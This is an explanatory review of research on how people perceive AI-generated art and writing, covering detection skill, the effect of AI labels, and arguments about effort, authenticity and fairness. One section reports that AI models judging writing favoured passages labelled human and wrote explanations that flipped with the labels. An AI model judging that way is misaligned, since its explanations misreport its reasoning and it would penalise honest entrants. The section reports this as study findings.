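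*StoryScope* (2026) describes features that could produce this impression. AI stories spell out their themes more and tend to follow a single plot line with few loose ends. Human stories move around in time more and leave more for the reader to infer. A human mystery might begin at the funeral and work backwards through several decades, while an AI version goes from the first clue to the solution. Someone reading for ten minutes in an online experiment may well prefer the AI version.

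The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on a blog, some by award-winning writers and some by AI, and asked visitors to rate them and guess who wrote each. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that visitors preferred the AI stories and could not reliably tell the difference. The visitors chose to take part, but readers of a fantasy author's blog presumably like the genre and know it fairly well.

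### Readers who can tell

Some people are excellent at recognising AI text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A chatbot wrote the other half, matching each published article's title, subtitle and approximate length, so readers could not use the topic to identify the AI text.

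In the first batch of 60 articles, four readers who never used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles, but they also labeled about half of the human ones as AI. Five readers who often used chatbots to write or edit caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. They had received no training and never learned which of their answers were wrong. Over five batches, the majority vote of these five misjudged one of 300 articles. They stayed accurate when the researchers had a chatbot paraphrase its articles or told OpenAI's o1-Pro, a more advanced model at the time, to make its writing sound human.

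The two groups also looked for different things. The inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and believed that people wrote more grammatically than AI does. The experienced readers knew which words chatbots overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They observed that human journalists readily repeat "says", while AI uses "notes" or "explains" instead.

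The five readers' vote was much more reliable than some of the readers were individually. One reader caught only 17% of the o1-Pro articles and none in the batch that the model wrote to sound human. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch used to test Anthropic's Claude. Voting removed most individual mistakes because the readers made them on different articles. Russell and colleagues had recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of an early high scorer, so the results show that such readers exist but not how common they are.

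The inexperienced readers were almost as confident as the experienced ones, averaging 4.0 out of 5 against 4.4, so confidence is a poor guide to who has the skill. Practice with chatbots is a more promising one. *Bot or not* similarly found that familiarity with AI helped but a literary background did not.

Practice helped much less with pictures. In the AI Art Turing Test, people who regularly generated or critiqued AI images averaged 65%, compared with 58% for those with almost no experience of them. Some of the difference between pictures and articles is probably because Alexander removed pictures with obvious flaws, whereas Russell and colleagues did not filter the chatbot articles for quality.

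Russell and colleagues did not ask which articles the readers enjoyed, so the experienced readers' accuracy in identifying AI articles doesn't show that they liked those articles less. They may well have, since they often gave a lack of originality as a reason for suspecting AI.

### What the results depend on

How the works are selected makes a large difference to the results. In one older poetry experiment, readers couldn't tell AI poems from human ones when a person had first picked the best AI poem, but they could when the researchers picked it at random. The AI Art Turing Test resembles the first case, since it used pictures submitted by people who make AI art. A viewer scrolling past unselected AI images would probably recognise more of them as AI and like fewer. But the human works had been selected much more strictly, since very few fifteenth-century paintings are still well regarded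 today.

Readers with training in writing can judge it differently from the public. In one blind comparison, graduate students from leading American writing programmes judged excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. They strongly preferred the versions by trained writers to those chatbots produced from prompts. But their preference reversed when the researchers further trained a model on a single author's complete works.

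Newer models may explain some of the change in results for fiction. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports experiments in which stories by the then-latest version of ChatGPT were nearly as good as human ones but less engaging. In the magazine Down To Earth, the researchers describe results from more than 2,000 participants and attribute part of the human advantage to a more varied style. Two years later, readers in *Bot or not* found the AI stories more engaging.

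That is not a clear measure of progress, because the human stories and the participants had changed along with the model. Poems by ChatGPT 3.5, an earlier model than the one in the Florida experiments, had already beaten poems by famous poets in Porter and Machery's test, so the form of the writing and the strength of the human work evidently matter too. A cleaner comparison would keep the human stories and the type of reader the same and change only the model.

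The biggest gap in this evidence may be length, since participants read almost nothing but poems, excerpts, articles and short stories. A single tidy plot, or a stylistic habit that seems elegant the first time, could become tiresome over a whole novel. A reader's preference for a short AI story therefore doesn't show that they would finish an AI novel.

Sales provide some evidence about whole books. Holloway notes in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* that, of the more than 14,000 self-published titles Chakrabarty and colleagues examined, those with signs of AI sold less. Buyers may have disliked the writing in the free sample or noticed poor reviews. But someone who generates a novel quickly may also spend less on its cover, editing and advertising, which could reduce sales even if readers didn't object to the prose.

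## How an AI label changes the judgement of the same work

The label effect is the change in how people rate the same work when they are told that AI made it rather than a person. Researchers have found it for paintings, music, poems and stories. It is usually small when people say how much they like a work and larger when they judge its skill, meaning or price. In some experiments it doesn't appear.

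### Separating the label from the work

To measure the effect of an AI label, researchers assign labels at random, so some participants see a false one. Comparing a human painting with an AI painting, both honestly labelled, can't isolate that effect, because the paintings differ as well as the labels. These invented ratings, on a seven-point scale, show why random labelling helps.

| | Labelled human-made | Labelled AI-made |
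|---|---|---|
| Picture by a person | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Picture by AI | 5.4 | 5.0 |

Each row shows the same picture under both labels, and its rating is 0.4 points lower with the AI label, which is the label effect. Each column shows both pictures under the same label, and the AI picture scores 0.4 points higher than the human one. An experiment with only true labels would show no difference, because the two effects cancel out and both pictures score 5.0.

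In many experiments, every participant sees AI work and only the label varies. This design can measure the label's effect, but it can't show whether the AI work is better or worse than human work.

### Queneau and GPT-4 with the labels swapped

*Exercises in Style* (1947), by the French writer Raymond Queneau, tells one trivial anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 ways. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took thirty of the versions from Barbara Wright's English translation. They gave GPT-4 one of Queneau's plainest versions and had it rewrite the story in each of the thirty styles, using only brief instructions such as "make it science fiction".

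The 556 participants each compared five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the intended style. One group saw no authors' names, a second saw true labels, and a third saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared as Queneau's. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's passage | AI models choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
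| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's passages. True labels removed that preference, and swapped labels increased it. The bias towards work labelled human, measured as the gap between the last two rows, is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models. If the labels only ever pulled people towards the passage labelled human, they determined about one in seven of people's choices.

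Participants judged how well a passage fitted a style, so the result doesn't measure how much they enjoyed it. The human label named Queneau and the translator, while the AI label named GPT-4, so some of the 13.7 points could reflect a famous author's reputation. Porter and Machery's poetry experiment has the same problem. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "an award-winning AI" against an unnamed human. The bias was about as large both times, but they ran these checks only on AI models, so it is still unknown how much Queneau's name influenced the human participants.

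One exercise, a lipogram written without the letter "e", showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4's attempt contained nine e's. People chose it 39% of the time when it was correctly labelled and only 18% of the time when it was labelled as the human version. Just over 30 people saw each set of labels, so the difference could be chance, but labels may also matter less when readers have a rule they can check.

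### Why the AI models reacted more strongly

All thirteen models showed a larger bias than people did. In a second experiment, fourteen models judged passages written by one another and by GPT-4. The bias was 25.8 points, so it was not specific to GPT-4's prose.

The models also wrote short explanations, which changed with the labels. For a Cockney version of the story, Wright spelled out the accent phonetically, while GPT-4 mostly added slang to ordinary spelling. With true labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 23% of the time, and one explanation for rejecting it was that it was "standard English with occasional slang". With swapped labels, they chose it 90% of the time, and another explanation was that Wright's version was "nearly incomprehensible".

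Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, a model judged the same two passages, once with the true labels and once with the labels swapped. The model's choice changed in about a third of the pairs. Arguments about vocabulary or following the rules of a style switched from favoring one passage to favoring the other about 30% of the time, but arguments about clarity did so only 9% of the time.

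Haverals and Martin infer that the models learned a human prejudice against machine creativity. They suggest that mentions of AI work in the models' training text often come with criticism. Developers then train models on people's preferences, which rewards agreeing with human judgement and could exaggerate the prejudice. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because the researchers did not vary how the models were trained. The models' explanations of their choices can't confirm it either, since the models wrote them after choosing. A model might instead treat a label as a hint about which answer the user wants.

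Whatever the cause, if a writing contest used such a model as a judge and showed it entrants' disclosures, it would probably penalise honest entrants more than a human judge would. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Price and skill fall more than liking

The best-known experiments on paintings were published in 2023. *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues) showed 30 AI paintings to 149 people, with labels of human-made or AI-made assigned at random for each person. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar) showed 28 images to 119 people, with half labelled AI-made. The table gives the drop in ratings under the AI label in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings ordinarily vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

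| What participants judged | Bellaiche and colleagues | Horton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Worth or expensiveness | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Skill | not asked | 0.48 |
| Profundity | 0.47 | not asked |
| Liking | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Beauty | 0.22 | not asked |
| Brightness | not asked | 0.21 |

The two teams appear to have calculated these figures differently, so the order within each column is more informative than a comparison across a row. In both studies, the AI label affected judgements of value much more than liking. In the experiment by Horton and colleagues, more than 70% of participants said they could not have told the two kinds of image apart without the labels.

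Everyone in these two experiments saw both labels, which could have encouraged them to compare the two. Horton and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 415 people, in which some saw only AI-labelled images and others saw the same images without labels. Participants still judged the AI-labelled images to be less expensive and less skilful, but the differences in qualities such as complexity and colourfulness were no longer significant.

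In a third experiment, participants rated a painting labelled human-made more highly if they had just seen one labelled AI-made than if they had just seen another labelled human-made. Part of the gap in side-by-side experiments may therefore arise because the comparison raises ratings of the work labelled human-made.

De Rooij's (2025) meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of many such experiments. The AI label's average effect was moderate for judgements of meaning and knowledge, including skill, and small for emotion and liking. It was also small for basic perception, such as how colourful a picture looks, though only six studies measured this. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of psychological research, describes a similar pattern for human art, where background information about an artist or a style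 increases viewers' interest and understanding more than their pleasure.

The results varied more from study to study than chance would explain, and de Rooij concludes that the bias is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how people see AI art. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reports that the bias was stronger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries. De Rooij told Dolan that many studies present AI as an artist working alone, whereas artists tend to use it as a material. Presenting AI as a lone artist could provoke a stronger reaction than the typical AI artwork would.

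A newer set of laboratory experiments found larger effects. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Will people embrace AI art?*, asked 60 Chinese students to rate 80 paintings, all made by AI. The students gave lower ratings to paintings labelled as AI-made, with differences ranging from 0.63 standard deviations for creativity to 0.92 for aesthetic value. Each painting kept the same label throughout, but a separate group had rated the two sets of paintings about equally without labels, so differences between the paintings probably don't explain the result.

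The same researchers found that an AI label had no significant effect when 102 other students rated possible uses for new materials, such as preserving flowers in resin. The evidence that the label made no difference was weak for novelty ratings and stronger for usefulness ratings. People may care less about who had an idea when they can judge whether it would work.

### A small drop for stories and poems

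Telling readers that AI was involved in a piece of creative writing lowered their ratings by an average of 6.2% across sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. For a story that would otherwise score 5 out of 7, that is about 0.3 points. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), which reported on the same project when it had fewer experiments, found no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories.

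The researchers tried to eliminate the penalty for an AI label in several ways, which Dolan (2026) describes in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. They varied the point of view, compared poetry with prose, and replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They had some participants first read about AI's impressive abilities, and in other experiments they gave the AI a name and a gender. None of this reliably reduced the penalty.

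A much smaller experiment, Todasco and Cesare's *Know Your Author* (2026), seems to contradict them. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two uplifting summer stories of about 200 words each. Each participant read one story, with an author line naming J. Taylor, "an American short fiction writer", an author line naming Claude, or no author line. The researchers excluded people who misremembered the author or failed a question about the story, which left 254 participants.

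Readers rated the story's creativity and originality, how much they enjoyed it and how willing they were to recommend it. The label had no significant effect on any of these ratings. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. The researchers had expected the unlabelled stories to score between the other two.

Participants had certainly noticed the label. They typically estimated that the story took 148 minutes to write when it was credited to J. Taylor and 6 minutes when it was credited to Claude. Yet their ratings of the story differed only slightly, if at all.

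Todasco and Cesare's 0.20-point gap between the human and AI labels is a drop of about 4%, not far from the 6.2% that Raj and colleagues found in their larger project. With around 80 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.4 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or larger than the one Raj and colleagues found. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that their experiment could reliably detect only medium effects. *Bot or not* also found only a modest difference when readers believed a person had written a story, so a small drop is the best estimate for short fiction.

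### When a person used AI for part of the work

Most of these experiments describe a work as entirely AI-made, but many creators would only have to disclose partial AI use. Horton and colleagues found that people valued visual art made by an artist working with an AI program less than purely human art, but more than purely AI art.

Writers seem to get less credit for their share of the work. In experiments by Raj and colleagues, readers judged a story just as harshly when they believed a person had used AI as a tool to write it as when they believed AI had written it alone. The experiments used both award-winning human stories and AI-generated ones. An author who used a chatbot only to suggest a plot could therefore be judged as harshly for admitting it as an author who generated the whole text.

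The effect of disclosing AI use may depend on the wording. A reader told only that a writer "used AI" could easily assume that a chatbot did most of the work. Saying that the chatbot corrected the spelling might do much less harm, but these experiments did not compare such detailed disclosures.

AI judges seem to distinguish between AI help and AI authorship. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested models that rate research papers. A statement that a paper's authors had used AI for help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any model's rating, but a statement that AI was the author lowered every model's rating. These results may not apply to novels, and human readers may be less forgiving of AI help.

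### Whose ratings change

*Defending humankind* (2023) reports four experiments in which 1,708 participants, on average, liked the same works less when they were labelled as AI-made. In one experiment, AI had made both paintings. But PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023) reports that the entire difference in awe came from participants who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human.

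Other experiments also found that the label's effect depends on how people feel about AI. In *Know Your Author*, people with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story labelled as Claude's than the same story labelled as J. Taylor's, while people with a high opinion of AI showed no gap. Zhang and colleagues found less bias among students who thought well of AI, and more bias among participants who had just read that a company might replace its artists with AI.

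Abel and Johnson found that the AI label lowered ratings of their short story by 0.28 standard deviations overall. The drop was 0.5 among readers who said they valued human writing more than AI writing, and close to zero among those who said they valued both equally. Readers stated this preference after rating the story, so some may have chosen an answer that justified their rating. Horton and colleagues, by contrast, found that people marked down AI-labelled pictures whatever their general feelings about AI.

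The evidence on age is mixed. In Pew's survey, young Americans were much more likely than older ones to say they would like a painting less if AI had made it, but in de Rooij's meta-analysis, the label had a stronger effect on older participants. Bellaiche and colleagues found no relationship with age in their first study, and Abel and Johnson found none for the story they used.

One possible explanation is that the meta-analysis covers experiments published up to September 2024, and young people's opinion of AI has worsened since then. People may also object to AI art on principle without lowering their rating of a particular picture. It is risky to assume from the survey alone that a label will put off younger buyers the most.

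### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Participants who see "created by AI" above a painting they have to rate may well guess what the experiment is about. Some might rate it low because they think the researchers expect it, or because approving of AI art seems embarrassing. Part of the label effect would then come from taking part in a study.

This is a serious concern when participants see both labels, as they did in the first two painting experiments and in the labelled parts of Haverals and Martin's experiments. It probably partly explains why several effects in Horton and colleagues' first experiment disappeared in their second, where people saw only one kind of label. But price and skill ratings still fell in the second experiment. In Abel and Johnson's study, the AI label lowered ratings even though each participant saw only one story and had no second label to compare it with.

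The students who rated uses for new materials saw both labels and still rated the two kinds of idea about equally, which suggests that people don't automatically mark down anything with an AI label. This isn't conclusive, because the students might have assumed that the researchers expected AI to be good at science.

Some researchers have looked for evidence that is harder for participants to fake. *Neural correlates of evaluative bias* describes two studies, with 125 people in total, that recorded participants' brain activity as they looked at equivalent paintings under different labels. Participants gave lower ratings to the paintings labelled AI-made. They showed a higher P300 (a brain response associated with attention) and higher alpha power (the strength of one of the brain's electrical rhythms) while judging the ones labelled human-made.

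This makes it less likely that people see the two kinds of painting the same way and merely report a difference. It doesn't rule out the objection, because someone trying to give the expected answer might also pay more attention to the human label. Guessing the expected answer probably inflates the effect in side-by-side experiments, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

### From ratings to sales

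The largest effects in the painting experiments were on price, but participants mostly estimated what a picture was worth, and none of them bought one. Someone who assumes that AI pictures sell cheaply may give a low estimate and still be happy to hang one on the wall.

Abel and Johnson's experiment is better evidence because readers could give up part of a real fifty-cent bonus to finish a story. The average offer was around 18 cents and differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%, between the two labels. However, readers whose ratings were one standard deviation higher offered only 4.8 cents more, so the drop of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings would predict a fall of only about 1.3 cents. A difference that small could easily go undetected in an experiment with 654 people. The result is compatible with no effect on spending, but also with a drop of several percent.

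Readers also made their offers in private. Abel and Johnson point out that some people might pay more for human work to show others what they value, which would make the effect larger for a painting in a living room than for a story on a screen. In January 2025, they noted that nobody had yet studied how labelling AI books affects sales. Chakrabarty and colleagues found lower sales for novels with AI text, but this doesn't show the effect of a label because those novels carried no disclosure.

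The effect of a label could depend heavily on how a shop displays it. A website that shows AI-labelled prints beside human-labelled ones resembles the side-by-side experiments, in which the label effect is larger and human work may even gain from the comparison. Readers may miss or forget a line of small print on a book's page. In *Know Your Author*, 43 of the 300 people recruited could not correctly say who was named as the author, although they had seen the author line just before reading a 200-word story.

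## Why it matters to people that a human made the work

An AI label doesn't change the picture or text, so people who lower their rating when they see one must care about something beyond what they can see or read. They tend to give one of four reasons: human work takes effort and skill, it expresses somebody's experience, it has a real connection to its maker, and it doesn't exploit other artists.

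*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) collected widely shared replies to a tweet about a children's book that its author had made in a weekend with ChatGPT and Midjourney. One reply complained of "absolute minimal effort", and another called it dystopian to teach children morality through a machine-generated book. A third said that children deserved better than "badly cobbled together STOLEN art and words".

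The third reply objects separately to the book's quality and to how it was made. A better model could fix the "badly cobbled together" part, but "stolen" would apply just as much if the illustrations were beautiful.

### Effort

The effort argument starts from the premise that skill and hard work deserve respect. A work that took a lot of both therefore deserves more respect than a similar one that took little. By this reasoning, an AI picture deserves less respect than a painting, since anyone can type a prompt in a minute.

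People sometimes treat effort as a clue to quality. In 2004, according to Big Think, Justin Kruger and three colleagues gave people a poem and told half of them that it had taken 4 hours to write and the other half that it had taken 18. The second group thought the poem was better. A similar test with paintings used 4 and 26 hours, according to the encyclopedia article *Effort heuristic*. FORRT's *The effort heuristic* reports that when another team repeated both experiments in 2023, the painting result held, but the poem result failed at the first attempt and was mixed at the second.

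Whether people treat effort as a sign of quality also depends on what they have in mind. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted some participants with the idea that good art takes effort and others with the idea that it takes talent. Participants took long hours as a sign of quality only when they were thinking about effort. For everyday drawings, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, found an "effort-derogation effect", in which effort counted against the work. Perhaps people assume that someone who spends a long time on a simple drawing lacks skill.

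The time spent on a work is a poor guide to its merit, because people can waste hours. A dull novel is no better for having taken ten years, and a great artist can make a wonderful sketch in three minutes. Someone who values effort can answer that the sketch also took several decades of practice, and that the artist's skill deserves respect however long the sketch took. The philosopher Kendall Walton, quoted in Dutton's *Artistic Crimes*, made the related point that for an all-powerful God, making the Grand Canyon is "hardly an achievement". We admire what people make partly because it is difficult for them. On this view, a model that draws an intricate city in seconds earns little admiration, though its user may earn some if getting the right image was difficult.

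Bellaiche and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people judged computer-made art less harshly after watching videos of robots physically making it. Seeing work being done seems to impress people even when nobody is making an effort.

### Communication

According to the communication argument, art conveys one person's experience to another. A model has never grieved, so it has no grief to convey, and a poem it produces about grief only looks like a message. Pope Leo XIV took this view when he said in a speech that "algorithms lack the spark of the human", as Lee (2026) reports in *Pope Leo Calls to Save Art From AI*. Some people dispute the premise that models experience nothing, but even if a model did have experiences, its story about a childhood in Ohio would not be a report of them.

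Some experiments suggest that people look for a mind behind a work. *The Mind in the Object* compared objects whose symbolic content came from a person with objects whose content came from software. People valued the human source in symbolic objects, but not in functional or purely decorative ones, and neither scarcity nor the maker's touch explained the difference. If so, people should care much more about who wrote a love poem than about who designed their wallpaper. In *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, people who believed that AI had made a set of artworks found them less sincere and less moving, but the difference in beauty was marginal.

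However, AI poems and pictures can move people who don't know that AI made them, so it is reasonable to ask what those people were missing. Sunsets can also move people, even though nobody is using them to communicate.

Dutton replies with an example from the philosopher John Dewey, in which people admire an object as a primitive carving and then learn that it is a natural accident. They can still call it jagged or graceful, but no longer witty or economical, because those words imply that somebody made choices. Similarly, a reader may take comfort from a poem about grief because its author seems to understand. If a model wrote the poem, the reader was wrong about that understanding, even though the comfort was real.

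The argument is weaker when the person using the model has something to say. Suppose someone whose mother has died spends a week generating pictures of the mother's kitchen and keeps the only one that feels right. The model has no feelings, but neither does a camera, and photographers still express theirs. The critic's best answer is that the model may have supplied whatever affects the viewer, such as a second cup on the table. The cup is part of the user's message if they asked for it, but if the model added it unprompted, the user has only recognised that it fits.

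Viewers can't see this difference in the picture, so an explanation may help. *Where does the bias begin?* found that people rated AI art less harshly when cues helped them find meaning in it. But such cues can also lead viewers to find meaning that nobody intended.

### Authenticity

According to the authenticity argument, a work's value depends partly on its history, including who made it and how. Two objects that look identical can therefore differ in value, and a generated picture lacks the kind of history that a painting has.

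Newman and Bloom's *Art and authenticity* (2012) tested two reasons why people might value an original more than a copy. The original is a unique creative act ("performance"), and the artist has physically touched it ("contagion"). Jarrett's *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (2012) describes two of their five experiments. In one, 180 people valued two paintings of the same scene. Those who thought two artists had painted it by coincidence gave the paintings similar values, while those who thought one artist had copied the other valued the copy much less and the original more.

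In the other experiment, 256 people read about either a sculptor or a furniture maker. They valued a bronze sculpture much more highly when the sculptor had worked on it by hand than when machinery had been involved. The difference was far smaller for furniture. An AI image rates poorly on contagion, since its user touches nothing, and arguably on performance as well. But these experiments used imaginary scenarios and predate modern image generators, so they show how people think about art in general.

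The classic objection to caring who made a work comes from forgery. In 1937, a leading expert hailed *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* as Vermeer's masterpiece. Han van Meegeren had painted it, and he confessed only while on trial for selling a supposed national treasure to the Nazis. The painting looked the same after he confessed. The writer Arthur Koestler argued that whether a work is an original is irrelevant to its merit, and that people who prefer an original they can't tell from a copy are confused or snobbish.

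Dutton gives the example of a listener who marvels at a pianist's speed on a recording of Liszt, then learns that engineers sped up the tape. The sound is the same, but the listener was admiring something that no pianist had done. Dutton thinks a forgery is wrong because it, too, misrepresents an achievement.

This defence of authenticity counts against a generated picture that somebody passes off as a painting, but not against an honestly labelled one, which misrepresents nothing. Dutton even allows that listeners might come to praise engineers for their "marvellous tempo-engineering".

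A more sceptical objection is that authenticity is a convention that mostly serves the art market. Adler (2023) calls it "a mutually agreed upon fiction". Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* describes a New York street stall that sold two paintings by the graffiti artist Banksy, each worth at least $150,000, for $30 each to a buyer who didn't know what they were. In *Art Forgers and the Deconstruction of Genius*, Taylor (2021) reports that most viewers who commented on an American news programme's profile of the forger Wolfgang Beltracchi admired him for fooling the experts.

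A convention can still matter to the people who share it. Most people would mind if a jeweller secretly replaced their wedding ring with an identical one. *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that even if the appeal of an artist's touch comes from magical thinking, that appeal doesn't necessarily lead people to misjudge art.

The maker's touch can't explain much about why people value human writing. In *Reconciling Authenticity and Reenactment*, Brost explains the philosopher Nelson Goodman's distinction between works such as paintings, where even an exact copy is not genuine, and works defined by a score or script, which nobody can forge in that sense. A cheap paperback of *Emma* is as genuine as an expensive one. A novel's authenticity depends on whether the named author wrote it.

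### Fairness

Developers trained their models on the work of artists and writers without asking them, and the models now compete with those people for jobs. If it is wrong to take people's work without consent and use it to undercut them, people have a reason to avoid AI art even when it is excellent. This argument doesn't depend on what art is, so it could also apply to a model that replaced translators.

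Artists report losing work. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professionals, most of whom strongly opposed using generative AI. The artists described overwhelmingly negative effects, including stress and fewer job opportunities. These are their own accounts, so we can't tell from them how many of the lost jobs went to AI. Some artists feel pressure from clients and bosses to use AI, while *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) describes pressure to avoid it at all costs or lose credibility.

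Defenders of AI point out that human artists also learn from work they never paid for. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* states that people, like models, draw on what they have already absorbed when they make something new. Taking someone's customers isn't normally theft either. A critic can accept both points and still object when a model learns from artists' work and then takes their customers, because an art student who studies a thousand illustrators doesn't become able to replace all of them at almost no cost.

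*Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (Kim, 2026) reports that new AI copyright lawsuits, mostly from music publishers, were still reaching American courts that month. Law360's *IP Notebook* calls the copyright theory about competition from AI works "unsettled".

Getting artists' consent to train on their work would address only part of the objection. One artist interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) felt that consent would make AI "a lot more ethical" but still worried that people would use the model to make derogatory images. A model trained entirely on licensed pictures could also put just as many illustrators out of work as one trained without permission.

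Artists don't agree on what would be fair, either. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) includes survey data from about 250 artists. In that data, 81% wanted developers to disclose their training material, but no form of payment had majority support. About 20% would give their work freely, and 22% wanted no payment as long as nobody made a profit. 61% saw AI as a threat to art workers and 46% saw it as a positive development for art, so at least a few held both views.

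### Five hard cases

The table shows whether each argument counts against works that test it.

| Work | Effort | Communication | Authenticity | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forgery of a long-dead master | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Photograph | If it was a lucky snapshot | No | Only if touch matters | No |
| Ready-made object | Yes | No | Only if touch matters | No |
| Master's quick sketch | Only if hours matter | No | No | No |
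| AI image refined over hundreds of attempts | Only if manual skill matters | Partly | If touch matters or the user hides the AI | Yes, if the model's training lacked consent |

Judging a work by the hours spent on it gives the strangest results. The forger Van Meegeren would deserve great respect for his enormous effort, while a Rembrandt sketch would deserve hardly any. The user who generated the AI image may also have spent longer on it than many photographers spend on a picture.

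A ready-made is an ordinary manufactured object that an artist presents as art, such as Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal. Crear (2012) writes that after Duchamp, any material thing could become art if an artist designated it so. Communication, unlike effort, can explain why people care about *Fountain*. Galenson observes that such works make viewers think about the artist's ideas and attitudes, including whether the artist was serious.

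Photography is the favorite comparison of people who defend AI art, because critics once said that the machine did the work there too. In an essay of the 1930s, the German critic Walter Benjamin argued that mechanical reproduction weakens a work's "aura", the authority it has from existing in one place with one history. A negative can yield any number of prints, so Benjamin saw little sense in asking which one was authentic. People admire photographs anyway, which suggests that art needs neither a unique original nor a handmade surface. The comparison is weaker on fairness, because building a camera didn't require copying the work of the portrait painters who lost business to photography.

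Fairness is also the only argument here that a user can't even partly answer by making hundreds of attempts at an image. The extra work can make the image more skilful and more personal, but it doesn't affect how the developers trained the model.

### Is the person who prompts an artist?

In *The AI Artist Paradox*, Heydon (2026) argues that no one who prompts can be an artist, whatever AI turns out to be. If the generator is only a tool, its makers designed the process and the user just presses the buttons. If the generator is a mind that makes creative decisions, it is the artist and the user is a customer or a curator.

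The claim about tools is too broad because it also applies to photography, where engineers design the cameras and photographers press the buttons. A photographer still decides where to stand and when to press, and those decisions largely determine what is in the picture. People who prompt vary widely in how much they decide, as users of chatbot fiction do, so it seems more sensible to ask how much of the result a user controlled than to rule them all out.

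In *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, Dolese (2026) describes expert prompting as a learned skill of refining an intention in response to what the model produces. Dolese argues that audiences don't easily see this skill and tend to regard the prompter as someone who selects pictures rather than makes them. This theory about audiences still needs testing. Selection can be creative, as *Fountain* shows, but choosing the best of 300 images doesn't show that the user could have predicted any of them.

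People who make AI art disagree about how much of the work the human creates. The manifesto of one project, Slopism, reads, "The machine generates. The human chooses." Allanweird, a Costa Rican artist, rejects that view and signs pictures jointly with Rocket, a persona built in ChatGPT. According to their manifesto, making the final decision does not make a person the creator of everything that led up to it.

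In *The A.I. an artist calls his brother questions its credit*, Schrader (2026) asked the chatbot for the best argument against giving it credit. It replied that "created with ChatGPT" would describe the process accurately, while a joint signature could suggest two independent artists. That is a good argument, but it isn't evidence of what the chatbot believes, because Schrader asked for it and Allanweird had supplied 1,148 earlier conversations as preparation.

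*Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026) explains that under American law, a person can earn copyright protection by selecting and modifying AI output, but not by prompting alone. For the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Copyright Office protected the text and the arrangement of the pictures, but not the AI-generated pictures. These ownership rules don't settle who is an artist, because a work can be art without anyone owning it.

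### The reasons people give

The public seems to talk most about feeling. In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 70 people, mostly students. About 64% agreed that AI art lacks emotional depth or a personal touch, and 61% that AI makes it harder to value originality. About 52% agreed that a perfect result without a visible process feels less meaningful. The sample is small, and people were responding to statements the researchers wrote, none of which mentioned consent or jobs.

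People may also not know why they dislike something, so it helps to look at what correlates with their ratings. In a second study by Bellaiche and colleagues, the label effect on liking and beauty varied with how much effort people saw in a painting and how strongly it suggested a story to them. For profundity and worth, it varied with people's attitudes to AI. This gives some support to both the effort and communication arguments, but it doesn't show that either perception caused the effect.

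Consent and employment are much more prominent concerns among artists, who supplied the training material and need the jobs. They may come to think better of the pictures and still have those concerns. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), a long-term study of Chinese digital painters, examined separately whether AI-generated works have artistic value and whether it is unethical to train models without permission. A follow-up, *Where Does the Human End?* (2026), found that painters kept revising their judgements as the tools improved, but that concerns about authorship, labour and copyright still limited what they would accept.

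## Public disputes over works made with AI

People often give the same reasons for demanding that a jury take back a prize or a gallery take down a picture as they do for preferring human work. In the best-documented disputes, people objected to AI work competing with human work, creators hiding their use of AI, respected institutions showing AI work, or companies using it to sell things. Disclosing the use of AI addresses only the objection to hiding it.

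### Winning against human entrants

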